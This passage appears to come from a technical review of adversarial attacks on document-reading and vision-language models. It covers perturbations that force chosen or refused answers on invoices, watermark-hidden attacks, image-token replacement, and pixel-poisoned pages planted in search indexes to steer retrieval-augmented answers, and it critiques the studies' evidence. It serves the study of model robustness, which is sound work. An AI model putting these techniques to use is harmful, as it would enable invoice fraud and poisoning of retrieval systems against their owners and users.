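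Even with a budget of 96, the patch can't erase the print. It can lighten black ink from 0 to 96 and darken white paper from 255 to 159, which leaves the ink at least 63 levels darker than the paper around it. The contrast is poor, but the print is usually still legible.

The attack with one question made the model refuse to answer, and a payment program that receives "No Answer" would probably stop and alert a person. A false amount would do more harm because it would look normal. The researchers give no success rate for amounts. A false amount could be easier to force than "No Answer", since most of its characters may already match the page, or harder, because the model would have to misread a clearly visible digit. The attack might produce "No Answer" just by making the page generally unreadable to the model. Testing whether the attack could change one digit in each total would have been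 more informative about fraud.

### Two chosen answers

The success rate for Pix2Struct stayed high when the attack targeted few questions and fell gradually as more were added. Some fall is inevitable, because an attack counts as successful only if every targeted answer succeeds. If each of five answers succeeded independently on 95% of pages, all five would succeed on 77%. The ANLS between Pix2Struct's outputs and the chosen phrases also stayed fairly high, so the attacker probably still controlled most of the answers on many of the failed pages.

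Donut behaved differently, with a success rate already close to zero at two questions. By comparison, if two answers each succeeded independently on 80% of pages, both would succeed on 64%.

Even if failures on the two questions aren't independent, they explain only part of a joint success rate near zero. Suppose the attack fails on 20% of pages when it targets each question alone, and the failures never fall on the same page. Then 40% of pages have a failure, and on the other 60% the attack can force either answer separately. If the joint success rate is near zero, the attack found no single image that forced both answers on nearly all of those remaining pages.

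One likely reason is that the two goals compete. In Donut, a single set of visual tokens must make the decoder write "No Answer" after one prompt and "Unclear" after another. Pix2Struct's visual tokens can differ between questions, which gives the attacker more freedom. If this explanation is right, Donut should be much easier to attack when both questions have the same target phrase, which the experiments never tried.

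The search may also have been too short or too crude. With the margin loss, a question stops contributing as soon as its chosen answer is barely ahead. The next steps then follow only the other question and can undo the first answer, so the search may alternate between the two. A hundred steps of 2 levels might not be enough to get both answers at once, but a loss that requires each answer to lead by a safety margin might help. Pintore and colleagues don't report how success changes with more steps.

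Another possibility is that "Unclear" is a hard phrase to get out of Donut. The 80% figure comes from "No Answer" alone, and nobody tested the second question and its phrase separately, which would be the easiest experiment to run first. On average, Donut's outputs kept some similarity to the chosen phrases. This would happen if one answer often succeeded while the other failed, because such a page scores about 0.5 in ANLS and zero in success rate.

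In the patch setting, Pix2Struct's rates were generally lower than in the whole-page setting when the attack covered several questions. Donut's rates started below 20% and again fell to nearly zero with two questions.

### Denial of answer

Pintore and colleagues call their untargeted attack "Denial of Answer", after denial-of-service attacks. They describe it as highly effective when it alters the whole page, with a success rate that is high for one question and falls as more questions must fail at once. Altering only a patch worked about as well. Against Donut, the success rate fell more gradually than in the targeted attack.

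These results are much harder to interpret than the targeted ones because both models were often wrong even on the unaltered invoices, where Pix2Struct scored 51.27 out of 100 in ANLS and Donut scored 41.14. The average ANLS can't be lower than the share of exact answers, so at most 51.27% of Pix2Struct's answers and 41.14% of Donut's were exact.

By the study's definition of success, an attack that changed nothing on any page would succeed on at least 48.7% of questions for Pix2Struct and 58.9% for Donut. The true shares are probably higher, because ANLS gives partial credit for near misses. Tito and colleagues tested a different model on part of the same dataset, and it scored 43.66 in ANLS but answered only 37.72% of questions exactly. With a similar gap of six points, an attack that changed nothing would succeed on about 55% of questions for Pix2Struct and 65% for Donut.

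An attack that did nothing would also succeed less often as the number of questions grew. At the minimum error rates, and if errors were independent, Pix2Struct would get two out of two questions wrong on 24% of pages and five out of five wrong on 3%. For Donut, the figures would be 35% and 7%. Real errors tend to cluster on difficult pages, which would make the decline gentler. The similarity between the patch and whole-page results is also less impressive, since both rates include the same errors from the unaltered pages.

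Some of the effect is real, because the ANLS between the outputs and the correct answers fell on the attacked questions, and errors made before the attack can't cause a fall. But Pintore and colleagues don't report the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones, which is the number that matters.

The same doubt applies only weakly to the targeted attacks. Pix2Struct's rate was nearly 100%, so it must have been high both for questions the model had answered correctly and for those it hadn't. Donut's rate of about 80% leaves more doubt. If Donut had answered 40% of the questions correctly on clean pages, and all of the attack's failures (about 20% of pages) were among them, the attack would have overturned only half of the correct answers. The real figure is probably higher, but it could be well below 80%.

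### What one step can do

The denial attack took a single gradient step of size 2. If the step uses only the gradient's sign, as PGD usually does, and starts from the unaltered page, no pixel value can change by more than 2 levels, so the listed budgets of 8 and 32 have no effect. A change of 2 levels is less than 1% of the brightness range, and people would be very unlikely to notice it on a scanned invoice. If Pix2Struct lost correct answers under these conditions, that would be stronger evidence of fragility than the budget of 8 suggests.

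The printed update omits the sign function, so it moves each value by twice its gradient and then rounds to a whole level. Any gradient below 0.25 in magnitude therefore has no effect. Gradients as large as 0.25 would be extraordinary across a page. Our invoice has 11 million colour values, and if each had a gradient of 0.25, changing them all by one level would shift the loss by nearly 3 million on a linear estimate. The loss for a short answer is usually a few units or tens of units. The researchers' code presumably uses the sign or rescales the gradient another way.

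They also allow for a small random starting perturbation but don't say whether they used one. If they did, the total change could exceed 2 levels. They list one set of denial settings per model, so it's unclear whether the patch version took a step of 2 levels or 24.

The attack on Donut raises a more serious puzzle because it used the margin loss, which is exactly zero when every correct token has the highest logit. An untargeted attacker wants to increase the loss, but the loss is flat at that point, so there is no gradient to follow. If Donut answers the question correctly, one step from the unaltered page therefore changes nothing.

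If the correct answer is "$1,250.00" and Donut outputs it, each token's margin is zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and the attack leaves the page unchanged. If Donut instead reads the total as "$1,259.00", one token has a positive margin, and the attack can make that token's error worse. As described, then, the attack on a single question would mostly damage answers that already contained a mistake. With several questions, the gradient from a mistake on one can incidentally damage a correct answer to another.

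Pix2Struct doesn't have this problem, because its attack used cross-entropy, which still has a gradient when the answer is correct. Either the code for Donut differs from the printed formula, perhaps through a random start, or the drop in Donut's ANLS comes largely from answers that were already partly wrong before the attack. The denial results for Donut should count as only weak evidence until someone determines which explanation is right.

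### Damage to the other answers

An attacker who changes one answer may want to leave the others intact, since many nonsensical answers would attract attention. Pintore and colleagues measured collateral damage as the share of untargeted questions that the model got wrong. They report that it was low for both models when the attack targeted a single answer.

That can't be literally true of most of Donut's answers. At least 58.9% of them were wrong on the unaltered pages, an average of 2.94 of the five per page. Even if Donut always got the attacked question wrong before the attack, the other four would still average 1.94 errors, a rate of 49%. The same calculation gives 36% for Pix2Struct. A measure that counts wrong answers would be at least this high before any attack.

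The printed formula doesn't resolve the matter. It compares each output with y*, which stands for the attacker's phrase in targeted attacks and the correct answer in untargeted ones. Comparing the outputs for unattacked questions with the attacker's phrases would give damage near 100%, since the model would be unlikely to output those phrases there. Perhaps the researchers compared the outputs with the model's own answers on the clean page, or measured the damage relative to the clean error rate. Both methods would be sensible and would fit the finding that the ANLS on unattacked questions barely changed.

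The targeted attacks probably caused few additional errors, which would make fraud harder to notice. But a stable ANLS can hide small changes, such as a single altered digit in a few of the amounts. A better test would be to count how often unattacked answers changed at all.

In the denial attack, the researchers wanted the perturbation to also spoil answers to questions it wasn't computed on, so that an attacker wouldn't need to know every question in advance. They had suggested that computing it over several questions might achieve this, but the other answers were largely unaffected, except that Donut lost some ANLS when the attack used one question.

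This failure is limited evidence about the models because the test used one small step, guided only by the answers to the chosen questions, and a longer search could behave differently. The unattacked questions were about different fields on the invoice, so the test doesn't cover new wordings of the same question, which Pintore and colleagues leave to future work.

### Is Donut harder to fool?

Targeted attacks succeeded less often on Donut than on Pix2Struct in every setting, even though the limits on the attack were looser. When the attack covered the whole page, each pixel value could change by four times as much as with Pix2Struct, and the search had five times as many steps. Both differences normally help an attacker, so the lower success rate suggests that Donut is more resistant to this kind of attack.

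The patch setting is closer to a fair comparison because the attacks on both models used the same budget, step size and rule for the patch's size and position. The number of steps still differed, with 100 for Donut and 25 for Pix2Struct. The result was under 20% for Donut and nearly 100% for Pix2Struct.

The design of the encoders could explain part of that gap. In Pix2Struct, a disturbance in the corner can affect the tokens around the supplier's name from the first layer on, and it also changes the normalisation of the whole image. In Donut's windowed encoder, the disturbance has to pass through several layers to reach distant tokens. Donut's decoder can still use the corner's own visual tokens, however, so a much more effective patch attack on Donut may be possible.

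The margin loss may also have made the attacks on Donut more fragile, because the narrow leads it allows can disappear when the saved file goes through the real software. Pintore and colleagues report success only after saving and reloading, so we can't tell how many of the failed attacks on Donut had worked during the search.

Neither the patch result nor the whole-page result is a matched comparison, which would need both losses on both models, a range of budgets with the same number of steps, and a set of questions that both models answer correctly on clean pages. The current evidence makes it more likely than not that Donut is harder to steer with a local patch, but the evidence is weaker for whole-page attacks. It doesn't show that Donut is safe, since an attack that works on nearly four in five invoices would be a serious problem for anyone who pays bills automatically.

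### Untuned models and known questions

The low scores on clean pages make it unclear whether the results apply to the models a company would use. Pintore and colleagues used public versions of Pix2Struct and Donut trained to answer questions about DocVQA's older industry documents. They didn't train them further on invoices, as a company probably would. When Tito and colleagues trained another DocVQA model further on PFL-DocVQA invoices, its ANLS rose from 43.66 to 90.17 and its exact answers from 37.72% to 81.40%, though that model receives OCR text as well as the image.

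A model trained on invoices would be right more often and perhaps more confident, so the correct tokens might have a larger lead over the alternatives and an attack might need a larger perturbation. But ordinary training doesn't aim at robustness, and a model can become more accurate while staying just as easy to manipulate. Nearly every targeted attack on Pix2Struct succeeded at a budget of 8, so the results don't show how much of that budget the attacks needed, or how much more confident the model would have to be to resist them.

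Pintore and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do, because their attacker knows both the model and the exact question. An attacker could not know more than this, but a stronger optimiser or more steps could achieve higher success rates with the same access, particularly against Donut. Pintore and colleagues also tested no defences, so the rates apply only to undefended models.

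No people looked at the altered pages either. The researchers call the whole-page changes imperceptible, which is easy to believe for Pix2Struct's budget of 8. A budget of 32 lets white pixels darken to 223, a light grey, by amounts that vary from pixel to pixel. An accounts clerk might mistake this for grain from a bad scanner or not notice it, but someone checking for tampering could well spot it. People can presumably still read the text outside the patches, but it is less certain that they would take a patch for a stamp or logo.

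Pintore and colleagues published the study in a book in 2026 and have released their code, so another group could easily check the clean error rates, the collateral damage and the single-step attack. Nobody appears to have published a replication on Pix2Struct and Donut. The closest follow-up, *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026), attacks newer models through watermarks and doesn't require the attacker to know the question. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly on the clean page. They also compared their attack with random noise of similar strength and had 15 volunteers judge whether the pages were still readable.

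## White-box experiments on later models that read text from images

Pix2Struct and Donut made so many mistakes on clean invoices that it is hard to tell how many errors an attack caused. Experiments on other models show this more clearly, partly because newer models read documents much better. The experiments also suggest that making a model fail is much easier than making it give a specific answer.

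### TrOCR and handwritten lines

Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR, the model that transcribes one line of text at a time, in November 2023, two years before *Counterfeit Answers*. They used its smallest version, with 62 million parameters, and 1,861 images from a standard collection of English handwriting. They measured the damage by the character error rate (CER):

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (number of characters in the correct text)

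CER is similar to the distance used in ANLS, except that it divides by the length of the correct text rather than the length of the longer string. The ANLS distance therefore can't exceed 1, while CER can keep rising as the output gets longer. If the correct text is "due" and the model writes "due due due", the eight extra characters give a CER of 8/3, or 2.67, even though the output contains the right word.

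Nearly invisible perturbations raised TrOCR's average CER above 1. In one example, a weak perturbation turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau" and "are" into "one". With a perturbation ten times as strong, TrOCR output a string of ordinary words unrelated to the line. After another tenfold increase, the perturbation was visible, and TrOCR output part of the alphabet followed by repetitions of "k /". Beerens and Higham attribute the highest error rates mainly to added text of this kind. A CER above 1 therefore means that the transcript is useless, but some of the original letters may remain.

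In their targeted test, they picked one token at random for each image and tried to replace it with the token that TrOCR ranked tenth at that position, without changing the rest of the line. The best of three attacks succeeded on 25.7% of the images, and the other two on 8.5% and 8.4%. Even the best rate is low for a single token that was already among TrOCR's top ten, especially since the attack on Pix2Struct made that model output a whole target phrase for nearly every invoice.

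The perturbations were far smaller, though, with successful ones having about 0.3% of the image's magnitude. Since no pixel value can exceed 255, the typical change was at most about 0.8 of a brightness level. Beerens and Higham don't describe rounding to whole levels, so some of the successful attacks might fail once the image is saved with whole-number pixel values. The search also stopped after at most 50 steps. The 25.7% therefore probably reflects how often a short search for tiny changes succeeds, rather than the limit of what an attacker could do to TrOCR.

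### An attack inside a watermark

Business documents often carry a visible mark such as "confidential", and software that reads them has to work despite it. In October 2026, Han and colleagues used such a mark to carry an attack. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across the page at a 45-degree angle, in black 24-pixel type at 30% opacity. The attack could then change only the pixels inside the strokes, which cover about 8% of the page.

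Those pixels may change by up to half of the full brightness range. On the white paper of our invoice, a watermark stroke starts as a grey of about 179 and can end anywhere between 51 and 255. The spaces between and inside the letters don't change.

The attacker doesn't need to know any question about the page. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, the two question-answering models in the study, compute the same visual tokens whatever the user asks, as Donut does. Han and colleagues therefore attack the tokens themselves. They compare each token of the altered page with the same token of the clean page by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a clean token zᵢ and its altered version zᵢ′, the penalty is

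ℓᵢ = max(0, cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′))

and the simplest loss is the average penalty over all tokens. The attacker lowers it by following gradients back to the pixels in the strokes. Once a token is perpendicular to its clean version its penalty is zero, and only the remaining tokens drive the search. This takes the weights of the vision encoder and of the connector, the layers that pass the visual tokens to the language model. It doesn't take the language model's weights. A version for Pix2Struct would need some adjustment, because there the visual tokens change with the question in the header.

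An average can hide a part of the page that the attack has barely touched. Suppose a page has 100 visual tokens, and the attack has brought 90 of them down to a penalty of 0.1, while the 10 tokens around the invoice total are still at 0.9. The average is 0.18, which looks like a success, but the model can probably still read the total. To deal with this, Han and colleagues divide the tokens into R groups, take the average penalty sᵣ within each group, and combine the groups with a formula that stays close to the largest value:

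L = (1/β) × log( (1/R) × Σᵣ exp(β sᵣ) )

They set β to 10. With the group around the total at 0.9 and the other group at 0.1, the loss is 0.83, and the group around the total receives over 99.9% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 10% in the plain average. For Qwen2.5-VL, the groups are the background and the regions that a separate layout detector finds on the clean page, such as paragraphs or tables. InternVL2.5 cuts a page into square tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole page, so each tile is a group and the thumbnail is another.

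### How many answers the watermark destroyed

The main test used all 5,349 questions in DocVQA's validation set, which cover 1,285 pages. Han and colleagues made one altered image of each page for each model, using 250 gradient steps. They used that image for every question about the page. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded the answers, and one wrong digit made an answer wrong. An attack counted as successful only if the model answered correctly on the clean page but gave a wrong answer, an irrelevant one or none on the altered one. Attacks could therefore succeed on 5,081 questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 4,919 for InternVL2.5.

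One control was the plain watermark. The other was random noise inside the same strokes, with the same average strength as the attack and three different random patterns per page.

| Model | Page | ANLS | Exact match | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Clean | 0.931 | 86.51% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Plain watermark | 0.910 | 82.70% | 4.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Random noise in the strokes | 0.903 | 81.81% | 5.21% |
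| Qwen2.5-VL | Attack | 0.035 | 2.03% | 96.81% |
| InternVL2.5 | Clean | 0.917 | 85.38% | – |
| InternVL2.5 | Plain watermark | 0.864 | 77.34% | 8.90% |
| InternVL2.5 | Random noise in the strokes | 0.873 | 77.98% | 8.29% |
| InternVL2.5 | Attack | 0.308 | 18.32% | 71.93% |

Qwen2.5-VL kept at most 162 of its 5,081 correct answers under the attack. The plain watermark covered the same print but lost the model only about one correct answer in 25, so covered letters can't explain the drop. Random changes of equal strength inside the watermark's strokes did hardly more harm than the plain watermark, so the strength of the changes can't explain it either. That leaves the direction of the changes, which the attacker computes rather than picking at random.

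This is much better evidence than the denial results on Pix2Struct and Donut. Both models here read the clean pages well, every success is a correct answer that turned bad, and the controls show how many would have turned bad anyway. It also shows that one altered page can spoil answers to questions the attacker never saw, which Pintore and colleagues' denial attack, using a single small step, mostly failed to do.

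The grouped loss accounts for part of the success. With the plain average and the same number of steps, the success rate was 87.60% on Qwen2.5-VL and 69.69% on InternVL2.5, so grouping added 9.2 and 2.2 percentage points. Grouping also made the search faster on Qwen2.5-VL. In a sample of 200 pages, the attack had eliminated 53% of the correct answers after 100 steps with the grouped loss, compared with 30% with the plain average.

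The attack also succeeded more often when the watermark covered more of the page. On the same 200 pages, with a slightly longer search, its success rate against InternVL2.5 was 23% when the strokes covered 2% of the page, 44% at 4%, 72% at 8% and 78% at 10%. The choice of word made little difference, with "copyright" working about as well as "confidential". On photographs that contain text, such as signs and packaging, the attack made 58% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers wrong and 56% of InternVL2.5's, compared with 6% and 8% for random noise in the strokes.

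These attacks don't let the attacker choose what the model writes. In one example, the page gives a figure of 26,761, but Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds". A payment program might accept that number or reject it as absurd. The success rate includes irrelevant replies and refusals as well as wrong values, so it doesn't show how often the program would receive a believable answer.

### Human readers, a document parser and the cost

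Han and colleagues showed 15 volunteers 200 pages each, a mixture of clean, watermarked and altered pages, and asked whether they could read all of the original text, numbers and symbols on each one. The volunteers could zoom in, and none saw two versions of the same page. They said yes for 99.2% of the clean pages, 98.4% of those with a plain watermark, 97.9% of those altered to attack Qwen2.5-VL and 97.6% of those altered to attack InternVL2.5.

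So the attack reduced readability by less than one percentage point beyond the watermark's own effect. The volunteers didn't have to copy anything out, so it's unclear whether they would have read every digit correctly. They also weren't asked whether the watermark looked odd. That matters for fraud, because the changes inside the strokes were typically about 31 brightness levels for Qwen2.5-VL and 51 for InternVL2.5, enough to make a grey letter look blotchy.

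The same method worked on MinerU2.5, a parser that converts whole pages into structured text. MinerU2.5 first detects the layout, then cuts the page into blocks and reads each one. The team attacked only the visual tokens of the layout stage and ran the full parser on 1,651 pages from a parsing benchmark. The output's edit distance from the correct text, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, was 0.055 on clean pages, 0.064 with the plain watermark and 0.839 under attack. A similarity score for tables, where higher is better, fell from 0.810 with the plain watermark to 0.167 under attack. On some pages the parser returned nothing, and most of the damage seems to have started with a wrong layout rather than misread letters. This test had no random-noise control, but random noise is very unlikely to explain such a large effect.

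The attack is slow, taking an average of 1,041 seconds (about 17 minutes) per page on Qwen2.5-VL and 470 seconds on InternVL2.5. Altering 1,000 invoices one after another for Qwen2.5-VL would take 12 days, which would hinder an attacker trying to poison a whole archive but not one sending a single false invoice. The attacker also has to know which model will read the page, though some altered pages worked on closely related models. Shrinking the page before the model reads it considerably weakened the attack on Qwen2.5-VL.

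### Making the model see a different picture

Han and colleagues push visual tokens away from their clean values without specifying where they should go. An attacker can also use the same cosine similarity to pull the tokens towards those of a chosen picture. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, from September 2026, tests this on Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. The attacker scales the chosen picture to the size of the original, then alters the original so that each of its visual tokens becomes more similar to the token at the same position in the chosen picture. If this succeeds, the model should answer any question as though it were looking at the chosen picture.

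The researchers used 469 pairs of photographs, aiming in each case to make the model mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. They asked the model separate questions about each altered photograph and counted a full replacement only if it named the chosen object, said that object was in the picture, and said the original object was not.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL: full replacement | Qwen3-VL: chosen object confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: chosen object confirmed |
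|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

With changes of at most 4 levels per pixel value, both models' answers confirmed the chosen object in about four cases out of five, but they omitted the original object in far fewer. When both objects remained, the answers often combined the two pictures. One described the tabby cat from the chosen photograph lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original.

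The study also ran the more familiar attack, which lowers the cross-entropy of a fixed target text for one question. This text attack achieved full replacement in about 24% of cases at a budget of 4/255 and did no better at 16/255, where the token method reached 72%. The text attack succeeded more often than the token method on the question it was computed for, but the model usually still confirmed the original object when asked about it directly.

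That result is relevant to Pintore and colleagues' targeted attacks, which also optimise the answer to a known question. If document models behave the same way, an invoice that yields a false total for one wording of the question might still yield the true total for another, and asking a second question would then expose the fraud. An attacker might avoid this problem by moving the image's visual tokens closer to those of a forged page.

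For an invoice, the chosen picture would be a copy of the same page with a different total. Nearly all the visual tokens would already match because only a few digits differ, which should make the attack easier than turning a dog into a cat. But crisp black digits are strong evidence, and a change of 4 levels can't make them visibly fainter. The study contains no documents, so it doesn't show which factor would matter more. The researchers also used a single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge all the answers and didn't check its verdicts against people's.

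Models differ widely in how well they resist such attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted attacks between random pairs of images, such as making a model call a military tank an ambulance. On Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small IBM model, more than 45% of the attacks succeeded at the larger budgets. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, the figure stayed near 2% at every budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust by design, or this attack may be poorly suited to it. Testing an attack tailored to Phi-3.5-Vision would help show which explanation is right.

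### Chosen phrases from a reusable perturbation

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. To reduce computation, Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tried a signal that an attacker computes once and adds to many pictures. First they produced an obviously artificial image that pushes a group of two to four models towards a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com", for any of 60 ordinary questions. Then they fed this image to an existing noise generator, which turned it into a pattern, with a budget of 16/255, to add to other pictures.

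The researchers combined seven phrases with seven pictures, including a scanned shipping bill and three screenshots, and put 15 questions to each of four small models. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers across all the groups of models they had trained against. Each pair had one answer for the clean picture and one for the altered picture.

The answer changed noticeably in 66.4% of the pairs. Content related to the chosen phrase appeared in 50 pairs, or 0.76%, and the phrase itself appeared word for word in two, both from Qwen2.5-VL with a screenshot of program code. Whether the attack seems powerful or a failure therefore depends on whether success means changing the answer or producing the chosen phrase.

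The 66.4% comes from a program that compares the wording of two answers. Many of the questions were open-ended, such as "Describe this image", and even a harmless change to the picture can easily alter the wording of a long description. Liu and Lao report no random-noise control like the one Han and colleagues used, so it isn't clear how much of the disruption is due to the attack. A language model that compared the same pairs by meaning rated 46.6% as substantially changed. The researchers checked these ratings against a second language model, not against people.

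The 0.76% rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker with full access could do. The noise generator was trained on photographs, and nobody optimised its output against the models, so much of the phrase probably never reached them. Liu and Lao think so too. One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave unchanged answers in all 2,205 of its pairs. Related content appeared in 1.1% of the other three models' pairs, which is still very low.

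Liu and Lao suggest three reasons for BLIP-2's odd result: the noise generator may not suit this model, BLIP-2 shrinks the image and condenses it to 32 vectors before passing it to its language model, and the other models may have dominated the search. They propose testing BLIP-2 on the original artificial image, without the noise generator, but didn't do so. Perfect stability under noise of this strength could also mean that BLIP-2's answers barely depended on the image.

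Some of the partial successes look relevant to documents. When the target phrase was "tell me your card number", one model described the shipping bill as a payment receipt and added an account number, a bank and a branch. Liu and Lao conclude that pictures of documents are easier to exploit because the model already treats text of that kind as likely. Their counts are too small to establish this. The bill produced 13 hits in 945 pairs and the code screenshot 11, but a photograph of a dog produced 8 and a screenshot of a chat none.

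### Planted pages in a search index

Companies with large archives usually have a search program pick out a few pages that seem relevant to the user's query before sending them to a model. Some of these programs now work directly from page screenshots. They turn the query and each page into vectors and rank the pages by similarity. DSE uses a single vector per page, while ColPali uses many. An attacker who wants a page to appear in the results only has to raise one similarity score, rather than control a sequence of tokens.

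Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, planted a page among 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They chose starting pages that ranked near the bottom for the test queries. Using about 30,000 training queries, they changed the page's pixels to make it similar to as many queries as possible, then tested it on 3,610 other queries.

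The planted page reached the top ten for 41.9% of the new queries on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali, and ranked first for 11.8% and 10.3%, respectively. These are averages over 100 starting pages, and the choice of page made very little difference. The vectors for ordinary queries probably lie close enough together that a page placed among them is fairly near a large share of them, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

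These runs set no limit on how much the pixels could change, and the page was visibly damaged. That would be a problem for an attacker who wants people to read the page, though it may not matter to one intent on sabotage. In a less damaging version, Zhuang and colleagues shrank the original page slightly and changed only a margin around it, which left the text intact. This worked almost as well on DSE, placing the page in the top ten for 40.0% of queries, but on ColPali the rate fell to 9.9%.

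An attacker who cares about only one subject has a much easier task, such as a seller who wants one product page to come up for "best budget smartphone". The team made ten groups of ten similar queries and optimised a page for each group. Every attempt put the planted page first for every query in its group, on both search programs. In tests with one starting page, the page still always made the top five when each step changed only about 1% of the pixels, or when the margin was only 3%.

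A page that the team had optimised on Wikipedia queries worked on some other collections but not on others. With DSE, it reached the top five for 69% of queries in a collection built from DocVQA and 53% in a collection of infographics. The rate was 7% or less on the other eight collections, including 1% on a set of French documents with French queries.

A planted page that tops the search results does no harm if the answering model ignores it. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, therefore attacked both search and answering with one planted page and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their loss is a weighted sum of a term that rewards similarity to the chosen queries and the cross-entropy of the reply the attacker wants. They tested three search models, including ColPali, with three answering models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, on collections of 1,000 and 1,538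 pages.

An attacker with full access to both models could alter a single page so that it came up in the search and steered the reply. This worked for one chosen query and also in a universal version, in which the page is meant to come up for any query and stop the system from giving a useful answer. Shereen and colleagues score the replies by how close they are in meaning to the attacker's text, so their results don't directly show how often the replies matched it exactly. Besides the weights of both models, the attacker needs a set of likely queries with their correct answers, some pages like those in the collection, and a way to add the altered page to the collection, such as publishing it on a website that the company copies into its archive.

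## Experiments that locate the failure inside the model

An attack's success rate measures how often the model answers incorrectly, but not where the failure occurs. The altered pixels might hide the letters, corrupt the visual tokens for text elsewhere on the page, or leave those tokens usable but mislead the decoder. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2026, nearly all on models other than Pix2Struct and Donut.

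### Moving the watermark off the text

Han and colleagues hid their attack in the strokes of a repeated watermark, which normally overlaps the printed text. To test whether the overlap mattered, they made two new watermarks for each of 200 DocVQA pages. They placed one preferentially over text blocks, with about 52% of its strokes inside them, and the other preferentially over blank background, with 1.4% of its strokes inside text blocks. On each page, both watermarks repeated the word "confidential" the same number of times and covered the same area, about 8% of the page. They then ran a separate 300-step attack with each version. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

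| Watermark favours | Model | Attack | Random noise in the strokes | Plain watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Qwen2.5-VL | 99.05% | 1.65% | 1.42% |
| Background | InternVL2.5 | 21.62% | 3.48% | 4.05% |
| Text | Qwen2.5-VL | 96.57% | 6.26% | 4.61% |
| Text | InternVL2.5 | 64.13% | 11.10% | 11.67% |

Covered letters can't explain Qwen2.5-VL's failures under the background attack. On the 182 pages with the least overlap, the strokes covered at most 5% of the dark pixels in text blocks, but the attack's success rate was still 98.99% against Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 19.53% against InternVL2.5.

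Han and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of how they divide up a page. Qwen2.5-VL encodes the whole page as one grid of patches. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of its encoder's 32 layers let every patch attend to every other, while the rest limit attention to windows. A change in the margin can therefore affect the tokens around an invoice total. InternVL2.5 divides the page into square tiles and encodes each one separately, along with a thumbnail of the whole page. A background change can affect text in its own tile, but it can affect text in other tiles only through the thumbnail or later, in the language model. Text also appears in both a tile and the thumbnail, so the model may have a second chance to read it.

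This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because it varied the watermark's position and not the encoder. The two models also differ in their training and language models, and the attack grouped their visual tokens differently. Moving the strokes changed both how much text they covered and how they were spread over the input patches. No one measured whether the tokens around the text had changed. The attack could have left those tokens intact and turned the blank areas into tokens that the decoder mistook for content. A better test on InternVL2.5 would compare strokes in the tile that contains the answer with strokes confined to other tiles.

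In the area sweep, Han and colleagues spread the watermark evenly over the page to keep its position roughly constant. They ran this sweep only on InternVL2.5, again with 200 pages and 300 steps. An input cell here is the 28-by-28-pixel square that corresponds to one visual token.

| Page covered | Input cells touched | Plain watermark | Attack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2.70% | 23.46% | 20.8 |
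| 4% | 34% | 5.65% | 44.23% | 38.6 |
| 8% | 62% | 9.46% | 71.99% | 62.5 |
| 10% | 70% | 13.76% | 77.64% | 63.9 |

When coverage rises from 8% to 10% of the page, the attack's success rate rises by 5.7 points and the plain watermark's by 4.3, so most of the attack's gain could be ordinary obstruction. The number of cells touched doesn't explain the trend by itself either. When Han and colleagues used smaller type and kept the area at 8%, the strokes touched 76% of the cells, yet the success rate fell to 66.8%. Solid rectangles covering 8% of the page reached 69.5%, too close to the result for letters to distinguish the two, so the attack doesn't seem to need anything that looks like writing.

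A watermark's position can matter as much as its area. On InternVL2.5, a watermark that covered 8% of the page but was confined to the background did slightly less damage than an evenly spread one that covered 2%.

### Swapping the layout decisions in MinerU2.5

The document parser MinerU2.5 allows a cleaner experiment because its layout stage, which sees the whole page stretched to a square, lists the blocks on the page before the reading stage starts. Han and colleagues combined the list of blocks from one version of a page with the pixels from another for 200 pages, 191 of which counted towards the text score. They again measured the output's edit distance from the correct text, where lower is better.

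| Layout decisions from | Pixels to read from | Text error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean page | Clean page | 0.062 |
| Clean page | Altered page | 0.072 |
| Altered page | Clean page | 0.843 |
| Altered page | Altered page | 0.847 |

The last row shows the full damage but not where it arises. In the second row, MinerU2.5 read the altered pixels almost as well as the clean ones once it had the right blocks, so the attack had not made the letters unreadable. In the third row, using clean pixels instead of altered ones made almost no difference when the layout decisions were bad, so the attack does not need altered pixels at the reading stage.

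Bad layout decisions alone raise the error by 0.781, and altered pixels alone raise it by 0.009. The sum, 0.790, is close to the 0.785 increase from the full attack, so interaction between the stages accounts for very little of the error.

The parser found no blocks on 37 of the 200 altered pages. On average, the share of a page's real content that fell inside the parser's blocks dropped from 90% to 41%. Missing text probably accounts for most of the error, but an error of 0.85 suggests that much of the remaining text was also wrong or misplaced.

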